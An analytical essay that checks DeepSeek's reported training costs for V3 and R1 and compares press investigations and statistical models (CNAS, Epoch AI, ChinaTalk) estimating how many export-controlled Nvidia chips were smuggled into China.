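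The training also required a modest amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the training, rising to around 8,000 by the end. With averages in that range, R1-Zero generated 20 to 45 billion tokens. Epoch AI allows eight operations per active parameter for generating and learning from each token, which implies that the chips ran at only 2 to 4 percent of their 16-bit peak. That would be poor for pre-training but is believable for reinforcement learning, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 percent for this kind of training in their main text, but the simulation in their appendix uses 1 to 10 percent.

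The GPU-hours listed for creating the fine-tuning data leave the smallest margin of any entry in the table. DeepSeek generated several answers to each question, discarded the wrong ones, and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, or around 4 billion tokens. If each chip generated 16 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second, 5,000 GPU-hours would yield about 14 billion tokens, or three to four candidates for every answer kept. That is enough, with little to spare, though larger batches would have produced more.

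Before DeepSeek released any of these numbers, Epoch AI estimated that R1's extra training cost about $1 million. The estimate was within a factor of four, partly by luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. Epoch AI guessed from DeepSeek's earlier work that each step used 65,536 answers, but the real number was 512. It also assumed that the chips would run about as efficiently as in pre-training, but they ran at roughly a tenth to a twentieth of that speed. Epoch AI had warned that the number of answers was its biggest uncertainty. The cancelling errors are a reason to treat outside cost estimates as rough even when they turn out to be close.

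### The argument from silence

While R1's figures were missing, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had left them out deliberately, because stating the computation "would show that they have more GPUs than their narrative suggests". They thought reinforcement learning and generating training data both needed a great deal of computing power. heise likewise thought a small data centre "even more implausible" for R1 than for V3.

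The argument depended on R1's training having taken a lot of computing power. DeepSeek later reported that it had used a quarter of the V3 cluster and about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3. DeepSeek had already admitted to owning 2,048 H800s, so saying that it had used 512 of them for R1 would not have revealed any additional chips.

The argument was weak even in January. Labs leave out training details for many reasons, including commercial secrecy. Epoch AI could also already estimate from the same paper that R1's extra training had cost less than training V3.

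DeepSeek had eight months to choose its numbers, and nobody outside the company has audited them. But they pass the checks above, so a sceptic would now need positive evidence that they are false. The disclosure removes one argument for a large fleet, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek's fleet was small. SemiAnalysis's estimate now depends on its unnamed sources.

According to the supplement, DeepSeek also used a different kind of chip, the A100, for preparatory experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. The $294,000 doesn't include this work, and the cost table doesn't show that the project used A100s.

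### The price of a run and the price of a fleet

The training figures spread quickly and were often misattributed. In January 2025 McKenna reported that DeepSeek said it had made R1 for under $6 million, but that figure was for V3. In September, ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared R1's $294,000 training figure with Dario Amodei's projection that building a new model could come to cost more than $100 billion, and said the projection appeared to have been "completely shot down". But the $294,000 covers only turning V3 into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The two runs total $5.87 million.

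SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but the two numbers measure different things. DeepSeek priced the use of 2,048 chips for about 57 days. SemiAnalysis priced the purchase of servers for every chip it believed DeepSeek could use, and estimated another $944 million for running them. Many readers nonetheless took the larger number as proof that DeepSeek had lied.

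SemiAnalysis's spending estimate is compatible with the training cost DeepSeek reported for V3. SemiAnalysis's two cost figures total about $2.5 billion, or $42,000 for each of the roughly 60,000 chips in its count. If that covers four years of continuous use, a chip costs about $1.20 an hour. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would then cost $3.4 million, less than DeepSeek reported. The four years are an assumption, and an average over several kinds of chip probably understates the cost of an H800, but even at double the rate, the run would cost under $7 million.

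SemiAnalysis was right that the $6 million figure is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent developing its models. McKenna reported that the investor Gavin Baker made the same objection, arguing that a lab could train such a model for $6 million only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters. DeepSeek's statement of what the figure excludes supports the general point, but not Baker's amounts.

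Denain and Wu compared the cost of companies' final training runs with their total spending on computing power for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024. They accounted for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese labs that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu stress that the sample is only three companies and that the margins of error are wide.

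If DeepSeek's share was similar, research and development computing for V3 and R1 together cost $26 million to $61 million. At $2 an hour, that would pay for about 1,500 to 3,500 H800s running for a year. Other models that DeepSeek developed in the same period would raise the figure somewhat. The total is well above the cost of the two published runs but far below Baker's figure of hundreds of millions. The work would need only a small part of the fleet SemiAnalysis described.

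That doesn't show that SemiAnalysis overcounted, because the number of chips used in a training run is only the minimum the lab had available. Sound figures for V3 and R1 also don't establish what hardware DeepSeek used for a later model such as V4.

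## What reporters found on the market for banned chips

Reporters who went looking for sellers in 2024 and 2025 provided much of the early evidence on whether a Chinese lab could have bought banned chips in large numbers, which DeepSeek's papers can't show. Many sellers talked freely because Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade. They also wanted customers, so they had a reason to exaggerate how many chips they could supply.

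### Dozens of chips at a time

The first of the big investigations, The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network*, appeared in July 2024. Its reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. Many said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. Most took advance orders and promised delivery within weeks.

For evidence beyond the sellers' word, the reporters also confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and saw transaction records, customs filings and photographs. But such records often support only part of a story. In March 2024, for example, a Shenzhen merchant received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and 40 from an exporter in Taiwan. The customs filings support the quantities and origins but don't specify the model, and only the merchant said that the chips were A100s. Nvidia also makes many gaming GPUs,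 most of which anyone may export to China, so the claim that these chips were smuggled depends on the merchant's word.

The newspaper also described a Chinese student who flew home from Singapore with six chips in his luggage, each about the size of a handheld games console. He said he earned $100 per chip. The Singapore broker behind the delivery, who goes by "Brother Jiang", told the newspaper that he avoided big orders because they would be "too conspicuous".

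Procurement documents are harder to dismiss, because a university recording a purchase isn't trying to attract customers. The Wall Street Journal found that Chinese universities and research institutes kept buying restricted chips in limited quantities after the rules tightened in October 2023, with Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the main buyers. Some of the chips were H100s, which, unlike A100s, can't have come from legal stock left over from before the ban. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips for a New York Times article published the month after the Journal's report. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) again used Chinese government records and named direct purchases by universities and research institutions as one of three likely routes for restricted chips.

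The Wall Street Journal could not establish the size of the market but thought it relatively small. It cited a CNAS estimate of 12,500 chips smuggled a year. CNAS later explained that this was a median forecast for 2024, made in October 2023, which assumed a concerted effort by smugglers. The sellers' own statements imply a higher number. If 70 sellers each sold 40 chips a month, they would sell about 34,000 a year. This total depends on the sellers' claims being true, and it counts some chips twice if the sellers supply each other.

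### Orders worth more than $100 million

In August 2024, The New York Times reported much larger deals. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu, drew on interviews with more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, and on visits to companies in three Chinese cities. According to Epoch AI, the newspaper found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor in Shenzhen's electronics market said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

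Another business owner told Swanson and Fu that he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to mainland China. He showed them photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged an April delivery for $103 million. The message is better evidence than his word alone because it gives a price and a date and involves a second person. But the owner chose what to show. A message about a planned delivery doesn't prove that the buyer paid, and photographs can't easily show that 2,000 chips arrived. The reporters cautioned that the scale of the trade was unclear and wrote that the sales described to them "would be" far larger than any reported before.

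A week or so later came the fullest description of how a large order works, The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024). An electric appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. It went to a broker in Malaysia, who arranged for it to set up a shell company there. CNAS retells the later steps:

1. The broker helped the buyer create a Malaysian business website and email address.
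2. He rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the servers temporarily, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them.
3. Some weeks later, the servers left Malaysia for China.

The precaution was necessary. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to a passage from the article that Epoch AI quotes. (In late 2025 a similar allegation about "phantom data centers" surfaced in connection with DeepSeek.)

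Qianer Liu of The Information interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and some authorised distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. People inside Nvidia's sales network could confirm how orders and inspections worked, but few people other than the broker and the buyer would have known what happened to the servers after the inspection.

Prices offer another way to test these accounts, because the reporters spoke to different sellers.

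| Goods | Reported price | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, mid-2024 | $32,400 | $32,400 |
| Server with eight high-end chips, mid-2024 | Roughly $300,000 | $37,500 |
| Hong Kong order, more than 2,000 chips | $103 million | About $50,000 |
| Appliance company's order, 2,400 H100s | $120 million | $50,000 |
| Server with eight B200s, mid-2025 | $489,000 | $61,000 |

The two large orders of 2024 cost almost the same per chip. Epoch AI lists a third order, in which a broker called Mike sold 4,800 chips for up to $230 million, or about $48,000 each. Prices in invented deals would probably have differed more, although anyone in the trade would have known the going rate. The servers cost more per chip than a single H100 partly because the price includes the rest of the machine.

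The size of the premium is also some evidence about supply. Sellers told The Wall Street Journal that prices had more than halved since the summer of 2023. By mid-2024 an H100 cost about 30 percent more in China than its usual price elsewhere, while an A100 cost more than twice as much. If hardly anyone could get these chips, they would have cost more. This evidence doesn't depend on any one seller's claims about volume, but it can't be used to estimate how many chips were smuggled, since a modest premium could also mean that few Chinese buyers wanted to pay for smuggled goods.

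The Hong Kong and Malaysian orders were similar in size, price and date, but they took different routes and Epoch AI lists them under different sellers, which suggests that they were two deals rather than one reported twice. The 2024 market deals for which Epoch AI gives a quantity total about 9,300 chips. CNAS wrote that six news outlets had independently reported evidence of smuggling "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips" in 2024. Apart from the fraud case in Singapore, the higher part of that range comes from a start-up founder's guess and from assumptions about deals that nobody described.

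### A billion dollars in three months

The best-documented trade came a year later and involved newer chips. Signs of it had already appeared in March 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that James Luo, a vendor in Shenzhen, had an order for more than a dozen Blackwell servers. The customer had put about $3 million into escrow, an account held by a third party until both sides meet their obligations. The reporters saw a contract and transaction records, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls. Those records are evidence that a customer was willing to commit money, but not that the servers arrived. Luo said only that he planned to ship them by mid-March.

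In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the Trump administration restricted the H20. According to Reuters's summary of the report, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025), distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces had sold B200s, H100s and H200s. Several began selling B200s in May to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI companies. Reuters could not independently verify the findings.

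The Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts, as well as company filings, and spoke to several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. A contract is stronger evidence than one trader's message to his supplier because two parties have agreed to its terms, and dozens of contracts from several companies would be difficult to forge. Even so, the $1 billion figure was an estimate rather than a count of goods. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) says the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" that amount. If one distributor sold a server to another, who then sold it to a data centre supplier, two contracts could refer to the same machine.

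Gray-market prices also inflate the dollar total. PC Gamer put the markup at around 50 percent over similar US products, so goods worth $1 billion in China would have cost about $670 million in the United States. At $489,000 per server, $1 billion buys about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 B200s. The number of chips would be higher if many were cheaper H100s and H200s, and Epoch AI assumes a total of 24,000 chips.

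A single distributor, Gate of the Era, had sales of nearly $400 million, according to Epoch AI. That is about two-fifths of the minimum total, so a mistake about this one company would change the result considerably. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that the company sold several hundred server systems. That is at least consistent with Epoch AI's figure, since $400 million would buy about 820 servers at a price of $489,000 each.

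Sellers advertised openly on Chinese social media, and some offered to test the machines for buyers. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes images of boxed servers with the logos of Supermicro and Asus, which assemble servers around Nvidia's chips. Both companies said they didn't know how their products had reached China, and the Financial Times did not accuse them of involvement. A logo identifies the assembler but not who took the server to China. A serial number would be far more useful, because the manufacturer could use it to look up the original buyer.

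Some of these servers may also appear in the American criminal case against Supermicro employees. The newspaper's investigation and the indictment cover some of the same months, and Supermicro machines were popular on the gray market. Epoch AI could not determine how much the two sets overlap, so adding the newspaper's $1 billion to the indictment's $2.5 billion could count many servers twice.

### The marketplace search

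CNAS tried to measure the market by counting advertisements. It ran automated searches of Baidu Tieba, a web forum where people also trade goods, and of two large shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao, then checked each result by hand. By December 2024 it had found 132 listings that claimed to offer export-controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards.

Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also stated how much stock they had. CNAS reports averages of around 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. The authors' figure for the implied total, around 100,000 H100s, appears to come from applying these averages to every listing:

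- Servers: 57 × 1,200 = 68,400 chips
- Cards: 75 × 400 = 30,000 chips
- Total: 98,400 chips

So claims from a subset of sellers on one site determine the total for all three. A few boastful sellers could pull the averages up a long way. The authors themselves call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and think that at least some listings are fake or offer counterfeit goods. (The Wall Street Journal thought convincing counterfeits of Nvidia's best chips almost impossible to make, but a seller can advertise chips without having any.)

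The stock figures are also hard to reconcile with what sellers told reporters a few months earlier. Some of the sellers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal had up to dozens of chips at a time, and most took orders before they had the goods. Such sellers may advertise whatever a supplier could provide. If ten sellers each list the same supplier's 1,200 chips, their listings will total 12,000. One seller may also post several listings, so the 132 listings may come from fewer than 132 sellers. Adding the 70 distributors that one newspaper found to the nearly 100 stores that another found could also count some sellers twice.

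Online searches are just as likely to undercount sales as to overcount them. Large buyers can get better prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating directly with suppliers, as CNAS points out, so big sales would rarely appear online. The appliance company found its 2,400 H100s through a broker. An online search could have missed that deal, even though it involved more chips than any of the small sellers claimed to handle in a year.

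The paper recommends treating the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. The listings support that conclusion well. The figure of 100,000 chips is too weak to support a more specific claim, even though it happens to match the start-up founder's guess at the number of H100s in China.

### What Nvidia denied

Nvidia's replies changed over two and a half years, and in most of them the company denied less than it seemed to. In July 2024 it told The Wall Street Journal that it did not sell restricted chips to China and expected its partners to apply the same standards. The article had described sales by other people, which Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied.

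A month later, Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told Swanson and Fu that "we cannot track products after they are sold", though the company would act if it found a customer breaking the rules. Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and may sell those through several layers of distributors. Nvidia could therefore easily have no evidence of smuggling even if there was a lot of it. It did inspect some large orders, but an inspector who saw 300 servers running in a rented room in Malaysia would have been reassured, and the broker had rented the room for that purpose.

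Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly about chip smuggling in spring 2025, during a debate over a planned rule that would have restricted chip exports worldwide. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) supported the rule and said that documented smuggling cases involved "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips". It also said that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Nvidia's reply that American firms should not "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways.

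Both anecdotes came from real cases. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traced the first to a woman caught in 2022 with 200 CPUs (general-purpose processors) under a false belly, and the second to two men caught in 2023. The CPUs were not AI chips, so the first story was a poor example for a post about AI chip controls. Nvidia responded to these two stories but not to the much more important claim about hundreds of millions of dollars. Its point about size was also too broad, because a whole server is heavy but the student from Singapore had carried six chips in his luggage. Both companies had a stake in the argument, since the rule would have limited Nvidia's sales abroad and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

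Jensen Huang went further that May, telling Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," in an interview that Fortune republished. He said a Grace Blackwell system, which can hold 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a pocket or a backpack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence'* took his denial to be only about Grace Blackwell. Although he had denied diversion of any AI chip, the reason he gave applied only to the largest machines. Smugglers in 2024 had mostly dealt in single cards and eight-chip servers, and the B200 servers that the Financial Times later described were about the size of a large suitcase.

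Huang's statement was wrong about the public record. Reporters had already seen customs filings and at least one contract, and prosecutors in Singapore had brought charges. He may have meant that Nvidia itself had not confirmed any diversion. That could have been true, but Nvidia had said it couldn't track its products, so the lack of confirmation would have been weak evidence that no diversion had occurred.

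Nvidia repeated the phrase to the Financial Times in July 2025. According to Engadget, Nvidia added that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because the company provides service and support only for authorised products. The argument that smuggled chips are a bad purchase has some merit, since buyers had told The Wall Street Journal that they worried about unofficial repairs. But some sellers offered three-year guarantees of their own, and the contracts suggest that many customers accepted the risk.

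By then Nvidia also had a specific reason to suspect diversion. It had stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang later testified that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to show Nvidia's inspectors some of the boxes in its data centres, Mollman reported. The suspicion wasn't proof, but Nvidia had just dropped a customer over it, which made "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" a very confident claim.

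After American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder and two other people in 2026, Huang shifted his emphasis to Nvidia's partners. He said Nvidia insisted on compliance and hoped Supermicro would improve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO urges company to fix export control compliance*.

Huang gave up the general denial on 3 December 2026, before the Senate Banking Committee. Answering the chairman, he said he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside. Nvidia had resisted saying this for years, which makes the admission more credible than one more accusation from a competitor. But prosecutors had already set out detailed allegations, so Huang risked little by making it. He stated it as a belief, and the reported remark includes no quantity, date or route, so it supports the claim that smuggling happens but not any particular estimate of its size.

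Senator Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement that Huang "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman reported that when she challenged Huang about his earlier denials, he answered that they were not a lie and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. That answer defends his view of one customer, but the May 2025 statement covered every AI chip.

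In his opening statement, which Mollman quotes, Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. This would still be true if a customer had diverted thousands of chips without Nvidia suspecting it. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps identify where its chips are, so the company may find it harder to claim ignorance in future.

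## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Adding up the deals that reporters found would not give a national total, because some chips may appear in two reports and many deals never became public. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the total from the cases they know about. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the total through the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI put it at 660,000.

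All three used Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates a result many times with randomly chosen inputs. For example, an estimator might assume that China has between 38 and 150 sellers of banned chips, and that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. A computer picks a number from each range, multiplies them, records the answer and repeats the process. ChinaTalk's simulation did this 200,000 times. Half of the answers lie above the median and half below it. A 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest 5 percent and the highest 5 percent of answers, so it is the range in which the estimators think the true number probably lies, if their assumptions are right.

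Repeating the draw shows how uncertainty about each input carries over to the total, but it adds no evidence. If the researchers had to guess how much a typical seller sells, the result still depends on that guess after 200,000 draws.

### CNAS's estimate for 2024

In their CNAS paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist modelled two ways of getting chips into China. In the shell-company pathway, small firms in third countries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, relabel them as uncontrolled goods and send them to trading companies in China. In the cloud pathway, smugglers set up a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia, which buys in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker and sends part of each order to China. Demand for cloud computing in the region is growing, so a large order would not look strange.

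| Pathway | Input | Assumed range |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
| Shell companies | Chips per seller per year | 204 to 12,000 |
| Cloud companies | Companies involved | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud companies | Chips each company orders per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies | Share of chips sent on to China | 40 to 99 percent |

The number of sellers comes from The Wall Street Journal's report of more than 70 distributors. Grunewald and Fist thought the true number could be half or double that. For the cloud pathway, they counted about ten mid-sized cloud companies in each of four countries and assumed no more than a quarter were smuggling. They capped each company's orders at 100,000 chips because larger orders tend to make the news.

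They put the probability that smugglers used only the shell-company pathway on a large scale at 75 percent, and the probability that they used both pathways at 20 percent. The remaining 5 percent covered the possibility that this account of the smuggling was wrong. The shell-company pathway therefore has a weight of 95 percent, so its two inputs largely determine the result.

A reader can reproduce the estimate with a calculator. When the two ends of a range are this far apart, the best way to find its middle is to multiply them and take the square root. The result is larger than the low end by the same factor that it is smaller than the high end.

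- Sellers: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- Chips per seller per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Total: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The cloud pathway accounts for most of the difference between this figure and 140,000. The middle of its ranges is about 65,000 chips, and the simulation adds them in one out of five draws.

Readers can also recalculate the interval. If both inputs follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values, the shell-company pathway alone has a 90 percent interval of about 19,000 to 745,000 chips. Epoch AI lists the interval from CNAS's full model as 17,000 to 772,000. The paper gives a looser range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

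Most of this width comes from sales per seller. The top of that range is nearly 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers. The sales estimate is also the weaker of the two. In the press reports that CNAS collected, sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, and Grunewald and Fist made that average the bottom of their range. If they had used it as the middle, the shell-company total would have been about 15,000 chips. Their median implies that the average seller handled nearly eight times as many chips as those in the reports.

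The paper gives two reasons for going higher. Reporters had described single deals involving thousands of chips, and large professional smugglers may have escaped notice. But it also notes that the press is more likely to hear about large orders, which is a reason to go lower. Sellers' own claims to The Wall Street Journal imply about 34,000 chips a year, which is within the interval but less than a third of the rebuilt figure.

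Grunewald and Fist write that smuggling "more likely than not" exceeded 100,000 chips, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least that many. In the reconstruction, the probability of exceeding 100,000 is about 56 percent, which supports only "more likely than not."

The paper calls its result "a high-level distribution of possible outcomes" and warns that it probably underestimates the difficulties of smuggling, because it models how smuggling could succeed and not how it could fail. It was meant to help policymakers decide how much attention the problem deserved while better data was lacking. The estimate serves that purpose, since even 20,000 chips would be enough for a large training cluster. But it is a poor basis for saying that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips, because the same model allows for a number seven times smaller or five times larger.

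### Epoch AI's diversion model

Epoch AI built two models to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The diversion model starts outside China, with chips that allegedly left the legitimate supply chain, and the resale model starts with sellers inside China. Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote Epoch's report, reasoned that the two totals should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold.

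The diversion model uses allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e, and the chips apparently missing from the cloud company Megaspeed account for another 111,000. All the other cases together make up about a tenth of the total.

Juniewicz then made three adjustments:

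1. She reduced the two largest cases, because some of the chips may not have reached China. For Supermicro, she assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers did. For Megaspeed, she allowed for anything from none of the 50,000 missing chips to all of them.
2. She assumed that the reports and indictments were about 80 percent accurate overall, with a 90 percent interval of 61 to 94 percent.
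3. She divided by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to public notice. Her median was 25 percent, which means that for every chip in the known cases there are three that nobody has reported.

Using the midpoint of each range gives a close approximation:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 | 56,000 |
| All other cases | 28,000 |
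| Total after case discounts | 190,000 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 for accuracy | 152,000 |
| Divided by 0.25 for detection | 608,000 |

The model's own median is about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the last step reproduces almost that entire interval:

| Assumed detection rate | Resulting total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,520,000 |
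| 25 percent | 608,000 |
| 60 percent | 253,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

The table includes 60 percent because Epoch AI gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The difference barely changes the median estimate but changes the low end by about a third.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Juniewicz based her median partly on detection rates for other crimes, 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. She argued that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who identify one dishonest buyer can go back through its earlier orders. That holds for Supermicro, where the indictment covers a long series of shipments, but less so for a seller who moves 20 chips a month through friends and suitcases. Juniewicz acknowledged that nobody can choose confidently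 between 10 and 80 percent on the available evidence.

A single detection rate also applies equally to large and small schemes, although a billion-dollar customer probably attracts more attention than a student with six chips. If half of the large-scale smuggling has come to light but only a tenth of the rest, the total would be about 480,000 H100e. That is not much lower than 608,000, because the known small-scale smuggling would be multiplied by ten.

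The assumption about Megaspeed's missing chips has a larger effect. The same sum gives about 430,000 H100e if none of them reached China and about 785,000 if all of them did. This one unresolved case changes the national total by some 350,000 H100e, more than three times the number allegedly missing, because the model also scales up the Megaspeed figure to allow for similar cases.

Officials could replace the guess about detection with a measurement. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and ask the owners of a random sample to produce them. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of one million exported chips, each check would have a 1 percent chance of finding one missing. The chance that 229 checks would find no missing chips would be 0.99 to the power of 229, or about 10 percent. After 229 clean checks, officials could be about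 90 percent confident that fewer than 10,000 chips had been smuggled. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, though a larger stock of exported chips would require more.

### The resale model and the combined figure

The resale model closely follows CNAS's shell-company pathway. For 2024, Epoch AI used the same range of 38 to 150 sellers. For 2025, it used a wider range of 20 to 200 because fewer reporters had counted sellers that year. The range for sales per seller was again 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the three months when the US blocked H20 sales, Juniewicz raised the upper end to 40,000 chips a year to allow for distributors as large as Gate of the Era.

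She also changed how the simulation handles differences between sellers. A simpler model draws one average and applies it to the whole market, so a single high draw makes every seller large. In Epoch AI's version, sellers' sizes vary individually but also rise and fall together to some extent. She then assumed that reporters could find the dealers who handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, and increased the total to account for the rest.

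The resale model gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its highest estimates come from draws where the number of sellers and their average sales are both large.

To combine the models, Epoch AI repeatedly took a random result from each and averaged the pair, giving more weight to the diversion model. This produced the published median of 660,000 and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A weighted average of the two medians would have been less than 615,000. The combined figure is higher because both models have long tails of high results. For example, if both medians were 600,000, and one draw was three times the median and the other a third of it, the simple average of the two draws (1.8 million and 200,000) would be 1 million. Juniewicz notes that averaging pushes up the median and narrows the interval.

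The narrowing matters most at the low end, where the combined interval starts at 290,000 H100e but the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging reduces error when two measurements go wrong for unrelated reasons. It is less suitable here because the errors may be related and the main doubt is about which model is closer to the truth. Taking each draw at random from one model or the other would instead preserve the disagreement between them. With equal weights and lognormal curves, that method gives a median of roughly 600,000 and an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

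Epoch AI describes the total in its case list, nearly 300,000 H100e, as "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. It still considers it "almost certain" that the true total is higher than 300,000, since much smuggling goes undetected. The combined model supports this, with a probability of roughly 95 percent. But judging from their published intervals, the chance that the total is below 300,000 is about 20 percent under the diversion model alone and about 11 percent under the resale model alone. "Very likely" would be a safer description than "almost certain".

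### ChinaTalk's total and the three compared

ChinaTalk's estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, builds partly on CNAS's. He took CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each as an H100. He then ran his own simulation for 2025, which produced a median of 312,000 H100e and an interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The two medians add up to 452,000 H100e.

In CNAS's model, about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, which are slower than H100s, so counting every chip as an H100 would overstate their total computing power. Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate for that year to 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

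The low end of Zakaria's interval, 193,500, is the sum of the low ends for the two years, and the high end, 1,345,000, is the sum of the high ends. Adding the ends this way makes the interval wider than a true 90 percent interval, unless a high number in one year always meant a high number in the other.

He was unusually open about how easily the result could change. Before news of the Supermicro case, his simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. When he raised the lower bound in response, the median rose by 30 percent. He warned readers not to treat the results as definitive.

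| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Through 2025 | Through 2025 |
| Published median | About 140,000 chips | 452,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
| 90 percent interval | About 17,000 to 772,000 chips | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |
| Median for 2024 alone | 103,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 159,000 H100e |
| Median for 2025 alone | None | 312,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e |
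| Main evidence | Number of sellers and their sales | CNAS's result, press reports, Supermicro case | Indictments, press reports, sellers |

The figures of 140,000 and 660,000 cover different periods and use different units. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 chips, about a fifth higher than CNAS's 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as much computing power, because roughly half of the 2025 chips were faster Blackwells.

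The chip mix also explains much of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates for 2025. Their medians are 280,000 and 216,000 chips, a difference of 30 percent. Epoch AI assumes a higher share of Blackwells, so the difference grows to more than 50 percent when measured in H100e. The evidence for a high Blackwell share is fairly good, since the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip and the Supermicro indictment also mentions B200s.

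### Why agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation

The median estimates for 2024 are close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. All three estimates rely to some extent on the 70 distributors The Wall Street Journal found in July 2024. CNAS writes that the newspaper was able to "verify" 25 of them, but Epoch AI says only that the newspaper's reporters had direct contact with those 25. If many of the 70 were advertising chips they did not have, all three estimates would be too high.

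The researchers also knew each other's work. Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback, which probably helped remove mistakes but makes the similar results less surprising.

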